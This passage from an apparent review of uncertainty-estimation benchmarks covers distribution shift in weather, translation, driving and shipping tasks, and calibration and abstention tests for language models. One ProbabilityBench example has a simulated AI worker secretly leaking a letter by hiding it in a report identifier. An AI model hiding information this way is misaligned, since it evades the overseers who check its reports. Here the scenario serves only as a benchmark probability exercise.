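| Ensemble of ten boosted-tree models | 1.52 | 2.37 | 1.34 | 2.00 |
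| One FT-Transformer | 1.62 | 2.40 | 1.39 | 2.10 |
| Ensemble of FT-Transformers | 1.51 | 2.24 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Both ensembles combined | 1.48 | 2.25 | 1.15 | 1.82 |

Ensembling the boosted trees reduced the error on shifted data from 2.60 to 2.37 degrees, still 0.85 degrees worse than on matched data. The uncertainty estimates improved much more. A single model's estimates did no better than a random order, while the ensemble's area was a third below random.

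That gain is partly due to a weak starting point. A single FT-Transformer was already a third below random, and ensembling lowered it only to 37% below. On matched data, the single FT-Transformer looked slightly worse than the single boosted-tree model, but on shifted data it was 0.2 degrees more accurate and almost as good as the ensemble of ten.

Part of the gap between matched and shifted data may exist because a polar spring is harder to forecast, even for a model that has trained on one. Malinin and colleagues tested this by adding the missing kinds of data to the training set. Adding the missing climates alone lowered the boosted-tree ensemble's shifted error from 2.37 to 2.26 degrees, and adding the missing seasons alone lowered it to 2.16. Adding both lowered it to 2.04, still about half a degree worse than on matched data. More than half of the original gap therefore remained in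 what they describe as a test without shift. But the added rows seem to cover cold climates in the old season and warm climates in the new one, so even this model may never have trained on a cold climate in early summer.

### Why the best uncertainty measure depends on the task

Each member of the temperature ensemble predicts an average $\mu_m$ and a variance $\sigma_m^2$. The ensemble's total uncertainty is

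$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma_m^2+\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2,$$

where $M$ is the number of members and $\bar\mu$ is the average of their predictions. The first term is the data uncertainty, and the second is the knowledge uncertainty.

Total uncertainty was best for finding errors, with an F1-retention area of 52.4%. The disagreement measure that best detected shift, which compares the members' whole predicted distributions and not only their averages, scored 50.4%. But that measure was far better at telling shifted rows from matched ones, with an AUROC of 79.9% against 66.0% for total uncertainty. The precipitation task showed the same pattern.

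Suppose a storm is passing over a station in a familiar climate. The ensemble members predict the same mean and each predicts a variance of 4, so total uncertainty is 4 and disagreement is 0. At a polar station, where the climate is less familiar, each member predicts a variance of 1, and the differences between their means add another 1, for a total of 2. If these estimates are right, the expected squared error is larger for the storm, so total uncertainty correctly ranks it higher. But only disagreement is higher at the polar station. Total uncertainty makes the shift in climate harder to detect because it also includes the variability of the weather, which is present in every climate.

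The best model also depended on whether the task was to forecast accurately or to detect unfamiliar conditions. The FT-Transformer ensemble made smaller errors than the boosted trees on shifted rows, but its best AUROC for detecting shift from disagreement among its members was only 68.8%. The members may have agreed more often because they still predicted well.

Ensembles of neural networks also did best in a public competition on the same data. *More layers! End-to-end regression and uncertainty on tabular data with deep learning* (Bondarenko, 2021) describes the deep ensemble whose three variants took the top three places. Each network in the ensemble predicts a Gaussian distribution for the temperature, as the baselines do, and is trained on several related tasks at once.

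### Translation: from news to Reddit

The translation task is from English to Russian. The training data are 62 million sentence pairs, mainly from news and parliamentary proceedings. The matched evaluation set has 3,000 sentences from the news site Global Voices, and the shifted one has 3,063 from Reddit, with slang, typing errors and emojis. Professional editors corrected the Reddit sentences before translators wrote the reference translations, keeping the informal style where they could. The model receives the uncorrected text.

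The baseline is an ensemble of three Transformer networks. It scored 30.1 on news and 21.5 on Reddit in BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches the reference. A single network scored 29.5 and 21.0, so ensembling added about half a point on each set and did not narrow the gap between them. Unfamiliar language may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets contain different texts and BLEU depends on the text as well as the translator. Malinin and colleagues did not train a model on Reddit sentences, which would have helped separate the two effects.

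The ensemble's uncertainty hardly helped to find bad translations. For retention, Malinin and colleagues score each sentence with GLEU, a relative of BLEU that works better on single sentences, and subtract the score from 100 to get the error. The ensemble's retention area was 34.6, only 5% below the 36.4 expected from a random order, and a single network's area was also 5% below random. But no order could have reduced the area very much, because most translations had large errors of similar size, as even a good translation can use different words from the reference.

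The networks also generated better translations than their confidence scores favored. The ensemble produced five candidates for each sentence. Their average GLEU score, weighted by the ensemble's confidence in each, was 27.2, while the best candidate for each sentence averaged 33.3. Always choosing the best candidate would have gained about six points, compared with 0.4 from ensembling. No system could achieve that full gain in practice, because identifying the best candidate requires the reference translation. But the gap suggests that better confidence estimates could improve the translations as well as help decide which ones a person should check.

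Detecting the shift was easier than finding the errors. The ensemble's uncertainty separated Reddit sentences from Global Voices sentences with an AUROC of 80.1%, compared with 79.2% for a single network. The ensemble may have helped so little because misspellings and slang are visible in the sentence itself. On the development set, which compares Reddit with a different collection of news, the ensemble's AUROC was only 69.3%, so the result depends on the familiar text as well as the unfamiliar text.

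### Driving: several possible futures

The driving data contain 600,000 ten-second scenes from Yandex's self-driving cars in six cities. The model receives a map and the movements of cars and pedestrians during the first five seconds, then predicts where a given vehicle will go in the next five. It can offer up to five paths, each with a weight, and must also give one uncertainty score for the whole prediction. The training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain or snow. The shifted evaluation set comes from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and includes rain and snow.

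Yandex oversampled scenes where its own prediction system made mistakes and scenes from places where its cars drove less often, so the errors are probably larger than in ordinary driving, even on the Moscow scenes.

The obvious score, which averages the distance between the predicted and actual positions weighted by the model's confidence in each path, can reward a bad forecast. Suppose a car at a T-junction is equally likely to end up ten metres to the left or ten metres to the right. A forecast that gives each turn half the weight has an average error of ten metres, since one path is exactly right and the other is 20 metres off. A forecast that the car will drive straight ahead into the wall, ending midway between the two, has the same error. Malinin and colleagues show that the best strategy under this score is to predict a single compromise path.

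They therefore introduced a corrected negative log-likelihood:

$$\mathrm{cNLL}=-\ln\sum_{d=1}^{D}c_d\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-s_t^{(d)}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $c_d$ is the weight of path $d$, $s_t^{(d)}$ is its position at time $t$, and $y_t$ is the true position. At the junction, with a single time step, the forecast of two turns scores $-\ln 0.5=0.69$ and the forecast of driving into the wall scores $10^2/2=50$. Lower is better, and a perfect forecast scores 0.

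The table compares two types of baseline network. Behavioural cloning learns to imitate the paths that vehicles took, and the deep imitative model can represent more complicated distributions of paths. The last row comes from a later competition.

| Model | Average cNLL | Retention area | Area for a random order | AUROC for detecting shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, one network | 67.9 | 12.9 | 34.0 | 52.8% |
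| Behavioural cloning, ensemble of five | 65.2 | 10.6 | 32.6 | 52.1% |
| Deep imitative model, one network | 55.6 | 14.3 | 27.8 | 51.8% |
| Deep imitative model, ensemble of five | 56.7 | 15.2 | 28.4 | 50.9% |
| Second place in the 2021 challenge | 15.6 | 2.6 | 7.8 | Not reported |

Behavioural cloning had the worse average likelihood but the better retention area, because it more reliably gave high uncertainty to its worst predictions. Suppose one model has no error on nine scenes and an error of 100 on the tenth, which it marks as its least certain, while another has an error of 8 on every scene. The first model's average error is higher, at 10 compared with 8. But if a person handles each model's least certain scene without error, the first model's average falls to 0 and the second's only to 7.2. cNLL exaggerates this effect because it squares distances, so a few large misses can account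 for much of the average.

Ensembling lowered the retention area of behavioural cloning from 12.9 to 10.6 (lower is better) but raised that of the deep imitative model from 14.3 to 15.2. It reduced the distance between the true path and the closest predicted path for both types, so reporting only that distance would have made ensembles look clearly beneficial. A single behavioural-cloning network with Monte Carlo dropout had an area of 10.2, slightly better than the ensemble of five networks without dropout.

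The second-placed entry improved on all of these results without an ensemble. Pustynnikov and Eremeev (2021), in *Estimating Uncertainty For Vehicle Motion Prediction on Yandex Shifts Dataset*, used one network to predict paths and another, with a Gaussian-process layer, to estimate uncertainty. They pretrained part of the second network, but on the same driving data. Their entry's retention area was 2.6, compared with 8.6 for the third-placed entry (Tseng, Lin and colleagues, 2021, *3rd Place Solution for NeurIPS 2021 Shifts Challenge*).

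Most of this gain seems to come from better path predictions. The retention area was 66% below that of a random order, about the same as the 68% for the behavioural-cloning ensemble. The competition ranked entries by retention area, but we also need the average error to tell where the gain came from.

### Why the driving models missed the new cities

None of the baselines in the table distinguished the new cities from Moscow, since their AUROCs were all close to 50%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that data uncertainty may be high everywhere. A driver at a junction may turn either way in Moscow or Tel Aviv, so the uncertainty score rises in both cities. A car going straight on an empty road is easy to predict in any city. Many vehicles in the "shifted" scenes may therefore behave like those in the training data.

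The choice of score probably contributed too. The baselines average the likelihoods of the predicted paths, which mixes ambiguity about the future with disagreement between networks. In the weather task, removing a similar mixture raised the AUROC from 66.0% to 79.9%. The driving results therefore don't show that ensemble disagreement would also fail.

*Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) uses separate scores to detect distribution shift and to estimate prediction error. The first score estimates how common the model's internal features for a scene are in the training data. The second comes from a small network that learns to predict the size of the error. With both scores, a car can respond to an unfamiliar scene that looks easy and to a familiar one that is hard to predict. The first score reached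 an AUROC of 56.8% for detecting shift.

*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) raised it to 71.0%. Their detector needs to measure the model's prediction error before the vehicle's future is known, so they split the five seconds of observed movement in half. A new decoder, the part of the network that produces the forecast, predicts the second half from the first, and the detector compares this forecast with what happened. The original encoder, which turns the scene into features, stays unchanged, so the main predictions do not change either. De Vita and colleagues call this encoder pretrained, but it was trained on the Moscow driving data and is not a foundation model.

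The detector then computes how strongly the forecast's loss $\mathcal{L}$ would change if the inputs $h$ to the decoder's last layer changed slightly:

$$S=\lVert\nabla_h\mathcal{L}\rVert_2.$$

A larger $S$ is meant to indicate a less familiar scene. Using the gradient matters, because the loss itself had an AUROC of only 51.0%. The gradient may work better because it is more sensitive than the loss to forecasts that are precise but wrong. For a Gaussian forecast of one position, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the slope of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. A miss of 1 metre with $\sigma=1$ gives a slope of size 1, while a miss of 0.5 metres with $\sigma=0.5$ gives a slope of size 2, although its loss is lower.

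Results on a second dataset, Argoverse, raise doubts about the method. De Vita and colleagues removed left turns, right turns or fast driving from the training data and tried to detect them in the test data. The AUROCs were 70% to 79%, but the unfamiliar movements often had smaller gradients than the familiar ones, and the results varied more between runs. They attribute this to unstable training after removing so much data. A user who doesn't know in advance whether unfamiliar movements will score high or low can't set a threshold for a warning.

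Even on Shifts, the detector gives the higher score to the familiar scene in 29% of pairs. De Vita and colleagues also did not measure whether high scores coincide with bad path predictions in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor. They tested the method as a collision warning in a driving simulator, one second before impact. At intersections its AUROC was 96.1%, against 67.9% for the best alternative. But the simulated collisions were much easier to detect than a change of city, and on the merging task nearly every method exceeded 99%.

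### Shipping: when the relation itself changes

*Shifts 2.0* added a task from DeepSea, a company that plans routes for cargo ships. The model predicts how much engine power a ship needs, given its speed, its depth in the water, the time since its last hull cleaning, and the weather and sea conditions. A route planner can use these predictions to save fuel, but a large error could leave the ship short of fuel at sea. Sensors on one merchant ship recorded the data every minute for four years.

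The shipping data are split by wind speed and time. The Shifts Challenge website attributes the shift over time to marine growth on the hull and gradual changes in the sensors. Water temperature and saltiness also vary, but the data do not include them.

Malinin and colleagues also made a simulated version with the same inputs and split, in which a physics model supplies the power. Because the physics stays fixed, this version isolates the effect of changed inputs. A neural network's error rose by only 3% between the matched and shifted parts of the simulated data, from 1,084 to 1,116 kilowatts, but by 53% on the real data, from 1,296 to 1,985. Most of the real increase therefore probably comes from a changed relation between the inputs and the power, which is not covariate shift in the strict sense. Part of it could also come from the real relation being more complicated than the simulated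 one.

Another simulated set draws each input independently to produce 2.5 million combinations of conditions. Ships rarely travel fast in severe weather, so a model could learn a false link between storms and low speed that a test on real voyages would not reveal. This set includes fast travel in storms as often as any other combination.

The table gives root-mean-square errors in kilowatts and retention areas in units of 100,000 square kilowatts. The symbolic model is DeepSea's own, and the variational network uses variational inference.

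| Model | Error, real matched | Error, real shifted | Retention area, real | Error, simulated combinations | Retention area, simulated combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1,296 | 1,985 | 10.97 | 1,487 | 5.27 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,264 | 1,928 | 9.52 | 1,427 | 4.20 |
| Variational network | 1,255 | 1,916 | 9.57 | 1,458 | 4.53 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,243 | 1,895 | 9.13 | 1,446 | 4.32 |
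| Symbolic model | 1,403 | 2,366 | 17.51 | 1,213 | 4.55 |
| Ensemble of ten | 1,393 | 2,341 | 13.56 | 1,204 | 4.41 |

Ensembling ten ordinary networks lowered error on the real shifted data by about 3%. A single variational network had slightly lower error than the ensemble and an almost identical area under the retention curve.

The symbolic model was the least accurate on real data and the most accurate on the simulated combinations. Malinin and colleagues conclude that neural networks make better use of patterns in real voyages but fail more badly in unfamiliar conditions. But the symbolic model may have an advantage on the simulated test if its equations resemble those of the physics model that produced the answers. On the simulated combinations, the ensemble of ordinary networks had an 18% larger error than the symbolic model but a smaller retention area, because its uncertainty estimates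 made up for the larger errors.

It is not clear how a ship would benefit from this. Retention curves are computed as if someone corrected the least certain predictions, but no one on board could do so, because no one knows how much power a future voyage will need. A route planner could avoid routes with uncertain predictions or have the ship carry more fuel. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not test such decisions.

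### Pretrained models for tables

The weather and shipping data are tables, for which pretrained models now exist. A tabular foundation model such as TabPFN is pretrained on many artificial tables. A researcher then gives it a new table of labelled rows along with the rows to predict, and it returns probabilities without further training. Two studies from 2026 examined the uncertainty estimates of such models, but not under distribution shift.

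*High Performance, Low Reliability* (De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) compared four tabular foundation models with boosted trees and other methods on 112 classification datasets. The foundation models separated the classes better, with average AUCs of 0.874 to 0.890 against 0.862 to 0.864 for boosted trees. To test uncertainty, the researchers used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%, grouped the resulting label sets by size and measured coverage in the worst group. Boosted trees did better on this measure, averaging 0.532 to 0.544 against 0.494 to 0.517 for the foundation models.

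De Melo Costa and colleagues see a trade-off between performance and reliable uncertainty. The simplest method, which copies the labels of the most similar rows, had the lowest AUC (0.815) and the best coverage (0.637). But their coverage measure may penalise accurate models. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time. To bring coverage down to 90%, the procedure has to set the probability threshold so high that no label qualifies for some rows. These rows get an empty set, which can't contain the right label. The published definition does not exclude empty sets, and if they count as a group, the worst coverage is zero. Small groups can also have low coverage by chance.

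The experiment on 20 noisy artificial datasets is more convincing, because models are less likely to exceed 90% accuracy on them. The foundation models again had a higher AUC than boosted trees (0.924 against 0.889), but their worst-group coverage was lower (0.614 against 0.840).

Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models*, studied the prediction of numbers, which is closer to the temperature and shipping tasks. They compared TabPFN v2.5 with Gaussian processes on six mathematical functions and two real datasets. Each model gave an interval from $L$ to $U$ that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The score for an interval is

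$$(U-L)+40\times(\text{distance of the true value outside the interval}),$$

so a model can do badly by giving intervals that are too wide or by missing the true value. The factor of 40 comes from dividing 2 by the 5% of values that may fall outside.

Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was consistently better. On a problem about the buckling of structures, with 40 training examples and little noise, TabPFN's predictions had more than twice the error of the Gaussian process's, but its interval score was better, at 0.66 against 1.57. The Gaussian process's intervals were far too narrow, and almost all of its score came from values that fell outside them. With 160 examples, the Gaussian process had the better interval score as well, at 0.06 against 0.16. On the real datasets, TabPFN did better at predicting the control of an aircraft's elevators, and the Gaussian process did better on the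 movements of a simulated robot arm. Johnson and colleagues used default settings for the Gaussian processes, and changing one of them greatly improved the results on two functions where TabPFN had been ahead.

These tests used small tables, with at most 10,000 rows in one study and 1,600 training rows in the other. The Shifts weather task has 3.1 million training rows, and TabPFN's computation grows with the square of the number of training rows. A fair first test could give TabPFN and boosted trees the same few thousand weather rows, then compare their errors and uncertainty in the familiar climates and in the snowy and polar ones.

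## What changes when the model writes text instead of choosing a class?

A classifier can give a probability for every possible answer. A model that writes text has too many possible answers for that, so researchers need other ways to measure its confidence and to decide whether it was right. NaLUE, the collection of chatbot requests in the Plex suite, falls between the two cases because its answers come from a fixed list, but each is a short sequence that the model produces step by step.

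### One request, three labels

In NaLUE, the model writes three labels for each request, from general to specific. For "I want to order dinner using Uber Eats", the correct sequence is FoodDelivery, Uber, Order. There are 18 possible sectors for the first label, 77 domains for the second, and about 260 intents for the third.

The model predicts each label in the light of the earlier ones, so it has a new set of probabilities at each step. Tran and colleagues compute the entropy of each set and average the results:

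$$U(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}H(y_l\mid y_{<l},x).$$

Here $L$ is the number of labels, which is three, and $y_{<l}$ stands for the labels before label $l$. (The formula in the paper has a minus sign in front, presumably a misprint, because it would give the most certain predictions the highest uncertainty.)

Averaging entropy across labels can understate the model's uncertainty about a single label. Suppose a customer names a familiar delivery service but wants something the chatbot can't do. The model may be certain of the first two labels and evenly split between four intents for the third. The entropies are then 0, 0 and 2 bits, which average 0.67 bits. A request on an unfamiliar subject that splits the model evenly between two options at every step has a higher average, 1 bit.

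Tran and colleagues tested two kinds of unsupported requests. The wholly foreign ones share none of the three labels with supported requests. For the closely related ones, the team set aside 20% of the intents in each domain and treated them as unsupported.

| Model | Wholly foreign requests, AUROC | Closely related requests, AUROC | Closely related requests, precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
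| No changes | 0.987 | 0.877 | 0.535 |
| Plex | 0.997 | 0.890 | 0.543 |
| BatchEnsemble alone | 0.999 | 0.909 | 0.627 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.998 | 0.917 | 0.616 |

The unchanged model gave a supported request higher uncertainty than a closely related unsupported one in about one comparison out of eight. The problem would have looked solved in a test with only completely unrelated requests. Plex, which adds a Gaussian-process layer to BatchEnsemble, did worse than BatchEnsemble alone.

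The three separate entropies could also help a chatbot choose its reply, because their average doesn't show which one is high. If only the third is high, the chatbot can tell the customer that it works with this delivery service but can't carry out this request.

### Why free text breaks the earlier scores

*LM-Polygraph* (2023), which describes a software library of uncertainty methods, notes that text generation has an infinite or exponentially large number of possible outputs. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different five-token sequences.

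When a model writes text, many different sequences can be correct. "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, as Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) note in *The Illusion of Certainty*. Suppose a model writes the first 50% of the time, the second 40% of the time, and "Lyon" the remaining 10%. Its most likely wording has a probability of only 0.5, although the model is right 90% of the time. The entropy over wordings is 1.36 bits. If we first group the answers by meaning, we get the semantic entropy, which is 0.47 bits.

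One way to measure confidence in a text answer is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a ten-token answer has a probability of 35% and a twenty-token answer has 12%. Averaging over tokens, much as NaLUE's score averages over labels, reduces this problem. However, companies often don't give users access to their models' token probabilities.

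Users can instead ask any model to state its confidence as a percentage. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ConfidenceBench*, but warn that the stated number may partly reflect the wording of the prompt. Users can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, though this multiplies the computation required. Zhao, Sun and Xu (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Financial Foundation Models* that answers that agree can still be wrong, because they may all contain the same error.

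Written answers are also harder to mark as right or wrong. A program that looks for an exact match with "Paris" would reject "The capital is Paris". Researchers therefore often use a second language model as a judge, which makes errors of its own.

The older tasks still have recognisable forms in text:

| Task in the older suites | Form for a model that writes text |
|---|---|
| Calibration | Give a confidence that matches how often the answers are right |
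| Selective prediction and open-set recognition | Decline questions that have no answer or lack a necessary detail |
| Label uncertainty | Spread probability correctly over several valid answers |
| Covariate shift | Stay accurate and calibrated on new subjects or in other languages |
| Few-shot uncertainty | Give good probabilities after a few labelled cases in the prompt |

Open-set recognition corresponds least closely to its text version, recognizing unanswerable questions. A picture of a coyote looks different from the dogs in the training data, but an unanswerable question can be about a very familiar subject. For example, if an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog without mentioning the dog's weight, the model has to notice that the weight is missing.

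### Calibration on questions

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) was an early suite that scored language models on calibration and robustness as well as accuracy. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared uncertainty methods instead of models, on eleven datasets. Tomov and colleagues cite it for the view that methods based on agreement between samples usually perform best.

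Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of judging free text in *UBench*. They drew 11,978 questions from 24 datasets on language, knowledge, understanding and reasoning, and paired each with a right or a wrong answer. The model chooses one of ten intervals, from 0–10% to 90–100%, for how likely the proposed answer is to be correct, instead of answering the question itself.

On two datasets, this format gave Llama 3 8B ECEs of 7.5% and 5.8%, against 20% to 62% for four other ways of obtaining confidence. But with GPT-3.5, it did worse than a competing method on one of the datasets. A constant, uninformative confidence level can also score well here, as it could on the eye scans. If half of the proposed answers were right, always choosing 50–60% would give an ECE of 5%. Wang and colleagues report that the best open models among the 20 they tested were about as reliable as closed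 ones, but all of these models are now old.

ConfidenceBench, from July 2026, covers more recent models. It has 200 private multiple-choice questions, 50 each on spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the exact words of well-known texts, and facts that no one could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each of 15 models answered every question three times and gave a probability that its answer was right. A volunteer also took the test, with internet access and one minute per question.

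| Respondent | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning effort | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.121 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.141 |
| Random guessing with 25% confidence | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Within each generation of a model family, the larger model scored better. But a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did worse than the previous generation. Five of the 15 models were wrong at high confidence so often that they scored worse than random guessing with 25% confidence.

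ffrench-Constant and colleagues also emphasise that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is thin, because its score and that of Claude Opus 4.6 both round to 0.103. The Brier score also rewards accuracy as well as calibration. The volunteer got 70.5% of the questions right, and stating 70.5% every time would have given a score of 0.208. Varying the confidence from question to question cut that in half. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, which by the same calculation gives 0.143, and its varying confidence reduced this by only 28%. The model matched the person mainly by knowing more answers, while the person had a better sense of which answers were wrong.

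Part of the difference may come from the supposedly unknowable questions. On these, the strongest models stated 25% confidence but were right much more often. The volunteer got 28% right. One person wrote all the questions, and the wrong options may have contained patterns that the models picked up.

### Questions that have no answer

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench* to test whether models recognise when they should not give a definite answer. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion, or concern events after the model's training. Others leave out necessary facts or don't make clear what the user wants. The researchers created some of the mathematics questions by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary word problems.

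A response counts as abstaining if it expresses doubt, points out the problem or declines to answer. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknown facts to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had almost the same average recall, although larger models are usually more accurate.

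Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even in mathematics and science, which this training targets. They often invented the missing facts. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention, which got worse on one mathematics dataset.

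A small language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. If it misclassified abstentions and answers at the same rate, a model that abstained on 90% of the questions would appear to abstain on only 80%. Such errors shrink the differences between models, so they can't explain the gap between reasoning and ordinary models.

AbstentionBench tested models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and o1, but newer tests have found the same problem. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning models were still worse at abstaining relative to how well they answered questions, and they wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

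*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) extended the test to robots. Six advanced models received 6,069 pairs of an image and an instruction. When the object in the instruction was missing from the image, they abstained 41.3% of the time. When the instruction could refer to more than one object, they abstained 2.6% of the time. Abstaining isn't always necessary in the second case, since someone who asks for a cup may be happy with either of two. For GPT 5.4, more reasoning again meant less abstention.

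These results seem to conflict with ConfidenceBench, where GPT-5 scored better with standard or high reasoning effort than with low. This may be because ConfidenceBench requires the model to attach a probability to each answer, while AbstentionBench requires it to object to a question without being prompted to. Kirichenko and colleagues found more expressions of doubt in the written reasoning than in the final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but still answer it.

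Some of the failure therefore lies in how models report doubt, not in whether they detect it. Kirichenko and colleagues increased abstention with a prompt that described when not to answer. They doubt that prompts can fix what they see as a basic inability to reason about uncertainty, but their own finding about the written reasoning suggests a more hopeful view. Stronger models have not improved on every task. Larger models state better probabilities, but training for more accurate answers has often made models less willing to abstain.

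### Questions with several right answers

When a question has several correct answers, variation in a model's answers no longer shows that the model is unsure. Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) tested this with *MAQA*, a set of 2,042 questions that each require more than one answer, such as one asking for all the judges in a television contest. They measured how well different uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

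The uncertainty scores worked less well here than on questions with one answer. For Qwen1.5 7B, the AUROC of token entropy fell from 68.7% to 61.0%. For Mistral 7B, it fell from 66.1% to 61.5%, but hardly changed on factual questions alone. Yang and colleagues conclude that entropy and agreement between samples remain effective, but that is somewhat too strong for scores this close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

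Tomov and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion with some of the same questions. They asked for one answer instead of all of them, and estimated how probable each answer should be by searching Wikipedia for statements that support it. For a question that asks for the name of one princess in the film *Frozen*, they found 188 statements for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives target probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

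If $p^*$ is the target distribution and $p$ is the model's, then the expected log loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_k p^*_k\ln p_k=H(p^*)+\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p).$$

The entropy $H(p^*)$ is the data uncertainty, and Tomov and colleagues use the KL divergence as the measure of knowledge uncertainty.

When a question has only one correct answer, the data uncertainty is zero and the KL divergence is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely gives little to any one answer, including the right one, so high entropy reliably indicates a large KL divergence. If no answer has a probability above 0.5, the KL divergence is at least 0.69.

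This link no longer holds when a question has several correct answers. A model that gives Elsa 0.67 and Anna 0.33 matches the target exactly, so its KL divergence is zero. If Anna were the only correct answer, the same probabilities would have a KL divergence of 1.11. The model's output is the same in both cases, so any score based only on that output would be the same too.

Ensembles have the same problem. If each member is certain of a different answer, they disagree as much as possible. But if those answers are all equally likely to be correct, the average of their predictions is exactly right.

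The table shows how often a method gave the higher uncertainty to the question where the model's answer was further from the target. Random guessing would give a value of 0.5.

| Method | One right answer (TriviaQA) | Several right answers (MAQA) | Ambiguous questions (AmbigQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy, Gemma 3 12B | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
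| Semantic entropy, Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Disagreement among all three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Tomov and colleagues also trained small networks to estimate uncertainty from the models' internal states, but these did little better. On the most ambiguous questions, many methods gave higher uncertainty when the model was closer to the target.

The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Yang and colleagues tested whether an answer is right, and both Elsa and Anna are. Tomov and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities match the frequencies in Wikipedia. A model that usually answers "Anna" doesn't match them, but it makes no factual mistake. "Near random" overstates the practical failure, because many users would care more about factual mistakes. The mathematical point still holds, so high scores on questions with one answer don't show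 that a method works on other questions. Tomov and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and it is unclear how much their results would change with the strongest current models.

### Tests with known probabilities

Word counts only approximate the true probabilities. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) invented the worlds that the questions in *ProbabilityBench* describe, so they know the probabilities exactly. The model reads a short memo and estimates the probability that a journal will accept a paper, that a company will default on its debts, or that an AI worker has leaked a secret.

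The leak shows how the calculation works. The simulated worker files a report under a random identifier of 16 letters. Half of the time, it leaks a secret letter by writing it into the identifier at a position that depends on the type of report. The model sees the identifier and a range of $m$ letters that includes the secret one. Suppose the letter at the right position falls within the range. If the worker leaked the secret, that letter must be the secret one, which has a probability of 1/26. If not, the secret fell in the range with probability $m/26$ and the letter appeared by chance with probability 1/26. Bayes' rule then gives

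$$P(\text{leak})=\frac{\tfrac{1}{26}}{\tfrac{1}{26}+\tfrac{m}{26}\cdot\tfrac{1}{26}}=\frac{26}{26+m}.$$

The probability is 87% with a range of four letters, and zero if the letter is outside the range. The memo does not state this rule, so the model has to infer it from other memos with known outcomes.

Dai and colleagues gave 16 models 25 such examples and scored them by KL divergence. Eight were "decision models", which return a probability without writing an answer, and the other eight were ordinary text generators. GPT-5.6 Terra did best on journal decisions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two tasks. Decision models were much cheaper and accounted for ten of the 14 best combinations of price and quality.

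A further experiment tested a text version of few-shot uncertainty by varying the number of examples. On journal decisions, going from no examples to 50 improved the KL divergence of a decision model called Jev from 0.248 to 0.203, but worsened that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.199 to 0.411. Luna's score with 50 examples was worse than that of a model that ignored the memos and always stated the overall acceptance rate of 24.1%, which would score about 0.36, judging by the published entropies.

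With examples, both models improved on company defaults, but on the leaks Jev barely changed and Luna did best without them. Luna's predictions may have relied on coincidences in the examples. Every memo contains eight irrelevant details, such as the month of submission, and some of them will match the outcomes by chance in a small set of examples.

Dai and colleagues also used their worlds to evaluate calibration tests. They compared predictions with observed outcomes within many subgroups, as researchers must do with real data. Even the true probabilities appeared miscalibrated at every sample size they tried, because of the same kind of sampling noise that inflates ECE.

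ProbabilityBench is also limited by its memos, which follow fixed templates, and by its questions, which all have yes-or-no outcomes. The model therefore reads text but does not have to write any.

### What the text suites still lack

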